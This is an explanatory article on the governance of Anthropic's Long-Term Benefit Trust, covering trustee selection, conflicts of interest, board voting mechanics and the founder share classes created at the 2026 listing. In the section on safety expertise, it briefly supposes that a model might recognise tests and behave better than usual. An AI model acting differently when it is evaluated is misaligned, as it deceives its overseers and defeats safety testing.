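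## How are trustees chosen, and how independent are they?

The sitting trustees choose new ones, without a vote by the public or Anthropic's shareholders. When Stubbs joined in October 2026, the only sitting trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, as Cuéllar had left in August.

### How the trustees elect one another

In 2023, Anthropic announced that trustees would serve one-year terms and vote on new trustees. The terms are renewable, since Shah has served from the start. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It wanted people of strong character who understood AI's risks, its benefits and where the technology was heading. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the board's four seats in mid-2023, so the company's leaders had a large part in that choice.

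Morley and colleagues compared the later arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital, whose members pick their own successors. Neither investors nor a chief executive can pack such a body with allies. But its members may keep choosing people like themselves, and nobody outside can vote them out. The one-year terms partly remedy this, because each trustee must regularly satisfy the others. With only three or four trustees, though, refusing a colleague another year would be awkward.

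Trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but the trustees make the decision. If Dario Amodei objected to a well-known critic of Anthropic, for example, they could still appoint the critic. They might prefer someone less contentious, though, because they rely on the company for much of their information. It isn't public whether Anthropic has ever objected to a candidate.

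For example, when Fontaine was appointed in 2025, he said in Anthropic's announcement that his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and with the trust's own team, had convinced him that the company took the challenges of AI seriously. Any sensible candidate would want to meet the people who run the company. The meetings also let those people form a view of the candidate, and candidates who come away unimpressed will probably decline the post.

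The consultation is also circular, because the directors advise on the choice of new trustees and the trustees elect most of the directors. A director elected by the trustees can therefore comment on the people who will later decide whether to keep him on the board.

The S-1 of October 2026 largely restated the 2023 plan. On the filing's cover, Anthropic again described trustees with no financial stake in the company and named the same four fields of expertise: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It wrote that the trust "is intended to operate" this way, which describes the design but does not guarantee who holds the seats at any moment. The revised prospectus in November still gave the intended number of trustees as five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

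### Removing a trustee

Neither Anthropic's 2023 post nor the article by Morley and his co-authors lists any grounds for removing a trustee mid-term. The other trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague, so they would wait at most a year. The company and long-standing shareholders can also go to court if the trustees stray from the trust's purpose.

Any further rules would be in the trust agreement, which was still private as the listing approached. On 7 October, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement might set extra conditions on who could become a trustee. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also mentions an unpublished "Voting Agreement", in wording that implies the trust is a party to it. The blogger raised the possibility that this second agreement obliges the trustees to elect directors in a particular way, and thought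 the listing might soon make both documents public.

Theo Francis of *The Wall Street Journal* made a similar complaint two weeks later, the day after Stubbs's appointment, in an article that appeared in German in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). He called the trust opaque and wrote that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions that govern it. When Stubbs joined, outsiders therefore had to rely largely on the company's word that the trustees were independent, though the secrecy isn't evidence that the undisclosed rules are bad.

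### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the trust since 2023, and five of them have left.

| Trustee | In office | Position when appointed | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
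| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit | To become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health and poverty charity | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects | End of term |
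| Richard Fontaine | 2025 to present | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former judge | To become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Economist at the Brookings Institution and former Federal Reserve chair | Still serving |
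| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Harvard astrophysicist | Still serving |

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had left the Trust and Cuéllar had joined. It wrote that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which does not show whether they wanted to stay. Both praised the company as they left, and Shah credited them with helping to appoint two of its directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings.

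These arrivals and departures have left at least one seat empty for most of the trust's existence.

| Date | Change | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board chooses the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
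| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Stubbs joins | 4 |

The trust has not had five members since December 2023. After Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements in due course, but the first, Fontaine, did not join until 2025. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said it planned to add one more trustee, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar then left within a month, so Stubbs's appointment only brought the trust back to four. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a fifth trustee by early December.

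Some vacancies came at busy times. Only three trustees were in office in September 2026, when Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation ahead of the listing. A vacancy also leaves more work for the remaining trustees, who all have other jobs. Shah and Fontaine each run an organization, Stubbs is a professor, and Bernanke is a fellow at a research institute.

### Has the trust lost its AI safety expertise?

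The list of trustees only weakly supports the claim that the trust began with people who worked on AI safety. Critics often make this claim and add that the trust has since filled up with eminent generalists.

Of the first five trustees, only Christiano worked on AI safety by a strict definition. He did research on alignment, and before founding his own centre he had helped develop a way of training AI models on human judgements of their answers, which later became standard for chatbots. Matheny counts by a looser definition, since he had spent much of his career on the dangers of new technologies, including AI. Shah and Bahl ran charities that worked on health and poverty, and Robinson was a charity manager. Christiano and Matheny had both left by April 2024, more than two years before Bernanke arrived.

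So the generalists did not displace the specialists, but none of the four appointments the trustees have made since then has gone to an alignment researcher. Cuéllar, who served for about seven months, came closest to filling that gap. He had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, and a 2025 study he co-led informed a state law requiring large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents.

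A change in the trustees' backgrounds is easier to see in the table. Several of the first trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Shah had worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement. Many effective altruists regard a catastrophe caused by AI as one of the most urgent problems, so a trustee from that background might worry about it without being a specialist. Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs made their names in government, law and universities.

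This may have weakened the trust's commitment to preventing catastrophes, but it also made the trustees more independent of the company. Some of Anthropic's early investors and staff were effective altruists, and a trustee from the same circle could find it harder to oppose people who share his outlook and friends. Bernanke still seems to take the danger of AI seriously, even though he has never studied it professionally. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone.

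Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, put the criticism more carefully after reading the S-1, writing on 28 October that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is compatible with thinking well of the trustees. A good governance body would elect capable directors, insist on honest reporting and notice when managers ignored their own procedures. An AI safety body would also be able to judge for itself whether a model was dangerous, and would treat that as its main job.

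If Anthropic's staff told the trustees that a new model had passed its tests for helping people make biological weapons, trustees skilled in governance could check that the right people had run the tests and that nobody had hidden a bad result. They would need more specialized knowledge to see that the tests were too easy, or that the model might have recognized them as tests and behaved better than usual. Stubbs's training should help him spot a weak test. But supernovae don't react to being observed, so studying them has not prepared him for a model that recognizes that it is being tested.

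Anthropic has a reasonable case for choosing trustees from different fields. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, it argued that transformative AI would have large effects on global health, international security and society, so knowledge of technology and business would not be enough. It quoted Shah's view that trustees need "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Bernanke had led a powerful institution through a financial crisis, when he had to act quickly on poor information. The trustees mainly choose directors, and a gifted alignment researcher may be no better at that than a former central banker. Anthropic also employs many safety researchers who can explain the technical details.

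But those researchers work for the company that the trustees are supposed to check. Trustees who can't assess a technical claim must trust the staff or ask outside experts. One specialist among five trustees could help a good deal by telling the others which questions to press. Anthropic seems to accept that this knowledge matters, because its S-1 names AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields. None of the four current trustees is an AI safety specialist. Shah covers social enterprise, Fontaine national security and Bernanke public policy, while Stubbs adds science and some defence experience.

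The rules on independence may partly explain why. People who understand advanced AI models often work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or advise governments on regulating them. The three trustees with the most experience in AI safety or AI policy all left because of other work related to AI: Matheny gave up his seat because of possible conflicts with his organization's policy work, Christiano took a government job on AI safety, and Cuéllar joined Anthropic itself. A Nobel-winning economist or an astrophysicist is less likely to get such offers or face such conflicts. The trustees could still look for a university researcher to fill the fifth seat, and their choice will show how much weight they give to the criticism.

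### Rules on shares, pay and conflicts

In 2023 Anthropic said it had designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. It gave its fullest description of the rules when it announced Bernanke's appointment, saying that trustees own no equity, receive no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic called them independent of its management and investors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the arrangements in the listing documents should minimize trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance.

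These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest. A trustee with $10 million in shares might have to decide whether to replace a director who wants to delay a profitable model. If the delay cut the share price by a fifth, the trustee would lose $2 million by backing the director. A trustee with no shares would lose nothing and can decide based on whether the delay is wise.

The fee's effect on a trustee's judgement depends on its size, and Anthropic does not give the amount in its appointment announcements. A modest fee would matter little to someone like Bernanke. A large one would give a trustee a reason to stay in office and avoid quarrels. That trustee would mostly need to please the other trustees, since they decide who gets another term.

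The listing has made the rule a little harder to follow exactly. Index funds, which buy shares across a whole market, will probably buy Anthropic shares, so a trustee with an ordinary retirement account could own a tiny stake. A sensible rule would ignore holdings that small. Shares in rivals or suppliers could matter more, because a trustee who owned a lot of stock in another AI company might gain from Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's announcements do not mention shares in rivals or suppliers.

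They also don't explain what happens when a trustee's main employer has an interest in AI. Matheny left the trust so that RAND's policy work would not create a conflict, but Fontaine has remained a trustee while running a think tank that also publishes on AI policy. There may be a good reason for the difference. For example, RAND does far more research under contract to the US government, and Matheny may have been more cautious than he had to be. Without a published standard, an outsider can't tell whether the trust applied one rule to both men or left each to decide for himself.

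Charitable money raises a similar problem. Kahn reported that Anthropic said in October it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that could give to philanthropic organizations. Shah works for a charity and Fontaine for a nonprofit, and a donation to either organization would not break a rule against trustees owning shares. This doesn't suggest that either man has sought money from the fund. A simple answer would be for the conflict rules to bar grants to any organization that a trustee runs, or to make the trustee step aside from related decisions.

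### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's departure raised a harder problem. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organization, and return to Stanford University in the summer. In July he took over a behavioural sciences research centre and a scholarship programme there. He gave up both posts, effective 10 August, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

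His new job was chief global affairs officer, a position Anthropic had just created to lead its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide. He answers to Daniela Amodei, Dastin reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Within days, he had gone from helping to choose the people who supervise Anthropic's executives to being an executive himself. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the trust to take the job, and that the trustees would choose a successor under their normal process.

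Anthropic had clear reasons to want Cuéllar. It was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist its technology, and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its most powerful models to foreigners. Cuéllar had worked under three presidents and knew AI policy well. His friend Oren Cass, a conservative policy expert, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open-minded about the administration's positions. His record would have made him a strong candidate even if he had never been a trustee.

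No public evidence suggests that he changed a vote or softened his advice as a trustee in the hope of a job at the company. He had only just started at Stanford, which suggests that he hadn't planned the move long in advance.

Trustees who own no shares can still have a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A senior job at a company worth about a trillion dollars can pay far more than part-time work as a trustee, and executives usually receive shares as well. A trustee has moved to such a job before, so others may think they could too. Even if the company promises them nothing, they may hesitate to anger the people who could offer them a job, and may not notice that they are hesitating.

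The trust put Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's board in April, while Cuéllar was a trustee, so Cuéllar probably helped choose at least one of the directors who now oversee his employer. Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it first discussed the job with him, or whether he withdrew from the trust's business during the talks. There would be little to worry about if the talks began in late July and he stepped aside at once, but if they began in the spring, the trustees would have had good reason to want him out of decisions about the board.

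Other fields have rules for this. American federal officials must generally stop working on matters that affect a company once they start negotiating for a job there. An accounting firm can't audit a listed American company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit at the firm within the previous year. The trust could similarly require trustees to report any approach from the company, withdraw from decisions while they consider it, and wait a year before starting the job. A waiting period might put off some good candidates for the trust, and it would have deprived Anthropic of a well-qualified executive at a difficult time. But it would make the trustees' independence much easier to believe in. Anthropic's announcement of the move did not mention any such rule.

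### From customer to trustee

Stubbs helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences obtain Claude, then joined the trust that oversees Anthropic, which sells it. The worry is that he might have favoured Anthropic at Harvard in the hope of a reward, or that he became too friendly with the company to oversee it strictly.

The known facts about the Harvard decision give little support to the first possibility. The faculty had ordinary reasons for the switch, and Harvard was such a small customer that a seat on the trust would have been a disproportionate reward for the contract. No public evidence shows that Stubbs was discussing the trust with Anthropic when the faculty made its choice, six months before his appointment.

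Stubbs stepped down as an adviser shortly before he joined the trust. The timing is consistent with avoiding a conflict of interest, but The Harvard Crimson did not report why he left the role. The Crimson also reported that Cuéllar has sat on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019. Cuéllar left the trust more than two months before Stubbs joined, and no account appears to connect him with the choice of Stubbs. At most, the Harvard overlap suggests that the trustees and the company may be looking for candidates in a fairly small circle.

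The second possibility is more plausible but milder. Someone who relies on AI as heavily as Stubbs does may give its makers the benefit of the doubt. A satisfied customer's interests also differ from the public's, since he gains when a better model arrives quickly and bears only a small part of the risk if it turns out to be dangerous. But regular users also see the models fail, and Stubbs has written about one of those failures. Advising a university on AI almost certainly required him to learn a good deal about the companies that sell it, and barring everyone with that experience would leave the trust with people who knew less.

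Stubbs remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI while serving as a trustee. If that committee helps decide which products Harvard pays for, he will be advising a buyer while overseeing one of the sellers. He wouldn't profit from a sale, because trustees have no share in Anthropic's earnings, so the risk is mainly to Harvard, which might get less impartial advice. He could address this by disclosing his position to the committee and leaving the room when it discusses suppliers.

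Cuéllar's case is more troubling for the trust, because the prospect of a job at Anthropic could influence any trustee. Stubbs made his decisions about Harvard's AI tools before he had any power over Anthropic, and he can stay out of later ones. But unless the trust has an unpublished rule against it, he could also leave the trust for a job at Anthropic, as Cuéllar did.

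## What can Stubbs and the other trustees do?

Stubbs has one of the four votes that decide how the trust uses its Class T share. With that share the trust elects and removes directors, and a majority of the directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The trust can fill three of the seven board seats on its own, but it can fill a fourth only if a committee of the board agrees, and Anthropic's founders are expected to control that committee. Fortune's headline for Kahn's article on the appointment therefore overstated the trust's power when it said that the trust "controls" Anthropic's board.

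### How the trustees vote

The trustees hold a single share between them and must vote it as a unit, as Ortutay explained. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can't back different candidates for the board, so they have to settle any disagreement before they vote.

It isn't clear how many trustees must agree. American trust law usually lets a majority act for a trust with three or more trustees, unless the trust's terms require something else. If Anthropic's trust follows the usual rule, Stubbs and two colleagues could replace a director. A two-two split would leave the director in place or an empty seat unfilled. Deadlocked trustees can ask a court for directions, but that would probably take too long to help in a dispute over a product launch.

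Stubbs's arrival may have made it harder or easier for the trustees to act, depending on how the trust counts a majority. If it counts only trustees in office, they needed two votes when there were three of them and need three now that there are four. If it counts all five seats, they always needed three votes, so all three trustees had to agree before October, and now one of the four can dissent. With a fifth trustee, they would still need three votes under either rule, and ties would be unlikely.

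### The seat the trust cannot fill alone

Anthropic wrote on the cover of its S-1 that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors outright, and the shareholders elect another three in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The seventh director is an important exception to the trust's authority. The trust nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join the board or be removed.

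Zvi Mowshowitz called this Class T seat "trickier" than the others in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried similarly noted that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

The founders can't fill the seat alone either, since the trust has to nominate someone. But if they disagree, the current director stays. A director who lost the trustees' confidence but kept the committee's would remain on the board, and could cast the deciding vote whenever the other six directors split evenly.

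Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to oversee board nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's exemption to the trust's power over the board, and reports that the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. If so, the trust's formal power has allowed her to join the committee that can refuse the trust its fourth director.

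One reasonable argument for requiring the founders' consent is that, without it, three trustees elected by neither shareholders nor the public could replace most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. A joint appointment also pushes both sides towards someone they can each accept. But the trust exists for the rare cases in which the company's leaders and the public interest diverge, which is when the founders have the most reason to withhold consent.

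### Who holds the trust's seats

The trust has been slow to use its main power, electing directors. By November 2024, when it was due to gain the right to elect three of the five directors, it had announced only one, Jay Kreps. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025.

By April 2026 the board had seven members.

| Director | Joined the board | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | By 2023 | Shareholders |
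| Daniela Amodei | By 2023 | Shareholders at first; the 2023 plan would later give her seat to the trust |
| Yasmin Razavi | By 2023 | Later investors |
| Jay Kreps | 2024; left in May 2026 | The trust |
| Reed Hastings | 2025 | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Not stated when he joined |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | The trust |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". A majority requires four of the seven directors, but the company had publicly credited the trust with appointing only three: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. In an online discussion of the trust, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first concluded that the fourth must be Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, although Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. Another participant,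 Zach Stein-Perlman, persuaded Kingston that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

There is some evidence for both explanations. Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Kreps and Hastings but didn't say this about Liddell, which suggests that shareholders elected him. The 2023 plan also had the trust taking over Daniela Amodei's seat. But if the trust already had her seat when Hastings joined, it would have had three of the five directors in 2025, and "now" would be an odd word a year later. The word would make sense only if the trust had lost its majority when Liddell became the sixth director and regained it with Narasimhan.

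Kreps announced on LinkedIn on 22 May 2026 that he had stepped down, less than six weeks after Anthropic declared the majority. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors and the shareholders the other three, regardless of whether the fourth trust director was Liddell or Daniela Amodei. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps.

That departure helps explain why later accounts disagree. In October, UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a summary of the Fortune article, still described the trust as electing a growing share of the board and "eventually" a majority. Anthropic's S-1 uses a different measure from its April announcement. In the S-1, Anthropic promises the Class T directors a majority of the board's *authorized* members, counting vacant seats. The trust can therefore have four of the seven seats and still have chosen only half of the directors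 at a meeting.

Hastings and Narasimhan are the two remaining directors whom Anthropic has clearly identified as the trust's choices. Liddell or Daniela Amodei probably holds a third Class T seat, and who holds the fourth depends on who succeeds Kreps. If Daniela Amodei does hold one, it may well be the seat with special terms. The trust would then be formally responsible for her place on the board but unable to remove her without the consent of a committee she sits on. This is an inference from the published rules, as Ortutay described the seats without naming their holders.

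The three directors the trust is known to have chosen had all led large companies. In a comment that Kingston quoted, Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust had lost its AI safety experts without replacing them and was "putting non-AI-safety people on the board". The trustees might answer that directors of a company this size need to understand finance and management, and that Narasimhan also has relevant experience. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where a company can't sell a product until regulators have examined the evidence that it is safe. This may help him insist on better tests of a model.

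### What the directors can do

Directors owe their legal duties to the company, not to the trust, and must use their own judgement even if the trustees disagree. The trustees can persuade a director or threaten to replace one, but they cannot tell a director how to vote.

They also have no authority over the staff, and only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even after it had gained its full number of directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the S-1.

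Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, went further. When investors and customers asked about OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, he told them the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. One difference is that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, while Anthropic's must at least weigh shareholders' interests. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed. When TheWrap asked her whether a similar crisis could occur there, she said, "Yes, I think we could."

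Hadfield's view fits the law better. Any Delaware board can dismiss its chief executive, and a duty to consider shareholders doesn't prevent that if the directors think he is harming the company or its mission. But a majority would be hard to get. Unless a company's own rules require more, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors at a meeting, or four of seven when everyone attends. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors. If they opposed Dario's dismissal, four of the other five would have to support it, or all four of the others if Kreps's seat were still empty. Three votes would be enough if the Amodeis left the meeting, but directors can't normally be forced to miss a vote.

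Short of that, directors can order management to delay a model, refuse to approve spending, or demand better evidence. Much of this work happens in smaller groups, such as the board's safety and risk committee, whose members KSL listed as Narasimhan and Liddell. Hastings is the lead independent director, and the person in that post usually runs discussions among directors who don't work for the company. The directors the trust elects therefore have good opportunities to question management, even when they lack the votes to overrule it.

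### How a disputed launch might unfold

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in two weeks. Stubbs reads the safety results and notices that, to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, staff asked each question only once. A single refusal proves little, so he wants to delay the launch by a month to repeat the tests.

Stubbs can raise this with the other trustees or with Anthropic's leaders without a vote. If he wants the trust as a whole to recommend a delay, he will probably need two colleagues to join him. Even if they do, Dario Amodei could consider the trust's advice, decide the existing tests are good enough, and keep the launch date.

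The trustees then ask the directors to delay the launch, which takes four votes because all seven seats are full. The three directors whom the trust elects outright support the delay, and the three elected by shareholders oppose it. The seventh, whose appointment needed the nominating committee's consent, votes with management, so the delay fails four to three.

The trust's power to remove directors doesn't help Stubbs here, because the three directors the trust can replace freely have already voted for the delay, and it can't remove the seventh without the committee's consent. Ortutay quoted the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis as saying that trustees who disagree with the board must go to the effort of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

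The power would matter more if the seventh director had supported the delay but one of the trust's own three had voted against it. Three trustees could then replace that director with someone who shared their concern, and a second board vote might go four to three in favour. They would have to find and elect a suitable person and get the board to meet again within the two weeks. The new director would also have to look at the evidence afresh and might side with management.

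If the seventh seat were empty, the board would split three to three and the motion to delay the launch would still fail, because a tied motion does not pass. A motion to approve the launch would also fail, but that would stop the release only if management needed the board's approval. Management therefore has a large advantage when it can act without asking the board, and the trustees have more influence over decisions that must go to the board, such as selling the company or issuing new shares.

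### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the dangers of its most capable models, has given the trustees a role but no veto. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

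Seeing the evidence before a release may be more useful to someone with Stubbs's training than a formal vote on it. He could ask what result would have led the staff to delay. Management would find it awkward to release a model after a trustee had put a serious objection in writing. But the staff choose the tests and write the report, so his questions would depend partly on what they included.

Early in 2026 Anthropic adopted a looser policy, replacing its binding commitment to pause development in some circumstances with nonbinding plans. The trust made no public comment. The change showed that a trustee can rely much less on a company policy, which the board can rewrite, than on a right in the certificate of incorporation, which is harder to amend.

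### Advice and advance notice

The Class T share gives the trustees advance notice of certain major actions, as Morley and colleagues described. They can then object, or replace a director before a vote, but no one has to wait for their consent. The value of the notice depends on how early it arrives. Three trustees might have time to find and elect a new director in a month, but in two days they could do little more than object. It also isn't clear that an ordinary model launch would count as a major action.

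Most of the trustees' work is probably advisory. When Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the trust advises the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* described the trust as advising on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. In July, Anthropic went further and called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

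The trustees can't stop a deployment, so "check" is a strong word for their role, but their advice can carry weight because they also vote on directors' jobs. Narasimhan and Hastings owe their seats to the trustees and would take a call from Shah or Stubbs seriously. Dario Amodei has less to fear because the trust can't dismiss him. But he has spent years telling customers and employees that Anthropic has independent oversight, and it would embarrass him if a well-known trustee resigned in protest.

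Such influence works best when the trustees speak rarely and agree with each other. If they objected to every launch, management would take them less seriously. They also depend on the company for much of their information, which gives them some reason to keep their criticism mild so that its leaders continue to cooperate.

The stock market listing should help a little. Gadinis argued that investors would ask more questions of a public company, and that the pressure to answer them could matter as much as the formal structure. Listed American companies must also promptly report a director's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the public will now find out within days if the trustees remove someone from the board. That makes removal a more visible protest than it was when Anthropic was private.

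### Have the trustees ever opposed management?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected organizations could use it, so that they could secure their software. The Financial Times reported that the trustees had encouraged the limited release, which is the most specific claim about their influence.

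That claim appears to rest on the newspaper's report alone. Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's hacking ability, and no trustee appears to have publicly confirmed a role in it. Even if the report is accurate, "encouraged" could mean that the trustees changed the outcome by persuading executives who wanted a wider release, or only that they welcomed a plan the executives had already made.

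There seems to be no public case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. It isn't known to have removed a director, and nothing public suggests that it pushed Kreps out. It also did not publicly object when Anthropic loosened its safety policy.

This silence is hard to interpret. The trustees may have won arguments in private, and the public often never sees a good adviser's influence. They may have agreed with the company's decisions, which would be unsurprising if its leaders take safety as seriously as they say. Or they may have disagreed and concluded that they could not win.

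*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the trust has to be able to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its rules could easily leave it too weak to do so even if nobody intended that. The post was written before the S-1, which shows that the trust has real legal power. But the trustees have not yet publicly used that power against the wishes of the people who run Anthropic, so nobody outside the company can say how well it would work.

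## How did the stock market listing change who controls Anthropic?

After the listing, the trust could still elect a majority of the directors, but Anthropic's seven co-founders had gained a majority of the votes on almost everything else shareholders decide. They hold that majority through a new class of shares, Class F, which did not exist when Stubbs became a trustee.

### From the first filing to the first trade

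Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A confidential filing lets a company address the regulator's comments before investors and competitors can read the document. Stubbs was appointed on 21 October, and Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, $5 above the top of the range it had given investors, and trading began the next day.

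The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Six technology companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of stock privately, The Tech Portal reported. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

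Neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have said whether the filing date affected when Stubbs joined. The trustees had needed a replacement for Cuéllar since August, and a search that began then could have ended in October regardless of the listing. But Anthropic also had an obvious interest in showing investors a trust with four members instead of three. The fifth seat stayed empty, which suggests that nobody was determined to show investors a full trust.

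### The founders' share was a late addition

In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a corporate lawyer compared the seven drafts of the S-1 and found that the first did not include a founder share. Under that draft, the trust would have elected most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would have elected the other directors and decided general matters. A later draft added the Class F share.

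On 24 September, The Information broke the news that Anthropic wanted to give its co-founders majority voting control. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the change and had modelled it on founder control at Palantir, a data analysis company. Stubbs joined the trust almost four weeks later, so he could have known that it would soon share power with a bloc of founders.

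The founders' bloc may help or hinder Stubbs. It protects the trust's directors from hostile colleagues, because outside investors can no longer fill the remaining board seats with people who dislike Anthropic's mission. But if the trustees and the founders disagree, the trustees face seven people who have worked together for years and can agree on a position in one meeting. Thousands of funds and small investors would have been much less organized.

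### The five classes of share

Most listed companies with unequal voting rights have two classes of common stock. Anthropic has five, and sold only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Full | General shareholder matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats; one vote per share |
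| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund, a separate body that Anthropic announced days before Stubbs's appointment | Same as Class A | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company; a single share | None | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The trust; a single share | None | The election and removal of Class T directors |
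| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters, including some changes to the trust's powers |

Class N shares let Amazon and Google own large stakes without influencing shareholder votes. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Zvi Mowshowitz found in the S-1 that Anthropic distributes Class E shares almost entirely according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity, so employees who pledge more get more voting power.

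### Why the founders win every vote

In an election for one of the three board seats that the trust does not fill, a challenger with the votes of every Class A share would still lose by 50.1% to 49.9% if Founder LLC supported the sitting director.

The actual margin would be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. After the offering, each founder held about 3.2% of the class, or 1.6% of the total vote, Financial Express reported from the prospectus. Together, the seven founders' shares add about 11 percentage points to their 50.1%, so they would win by roughly 61 to 39 if every other shareholder opposed them. Without the Class F share, they would have had about 22% of the vote.

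New shares can't dilute this majority. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company recalculates the weight of the Class F share for each vote. The founders' disclosed percentages imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so Class F would now carry about 7.53 billion votes. If stock sales by Amazon and Google raised the number of Class A shares to 10 billion, Class F would carry about 10.04 billion votes, still 50.1% of the total.

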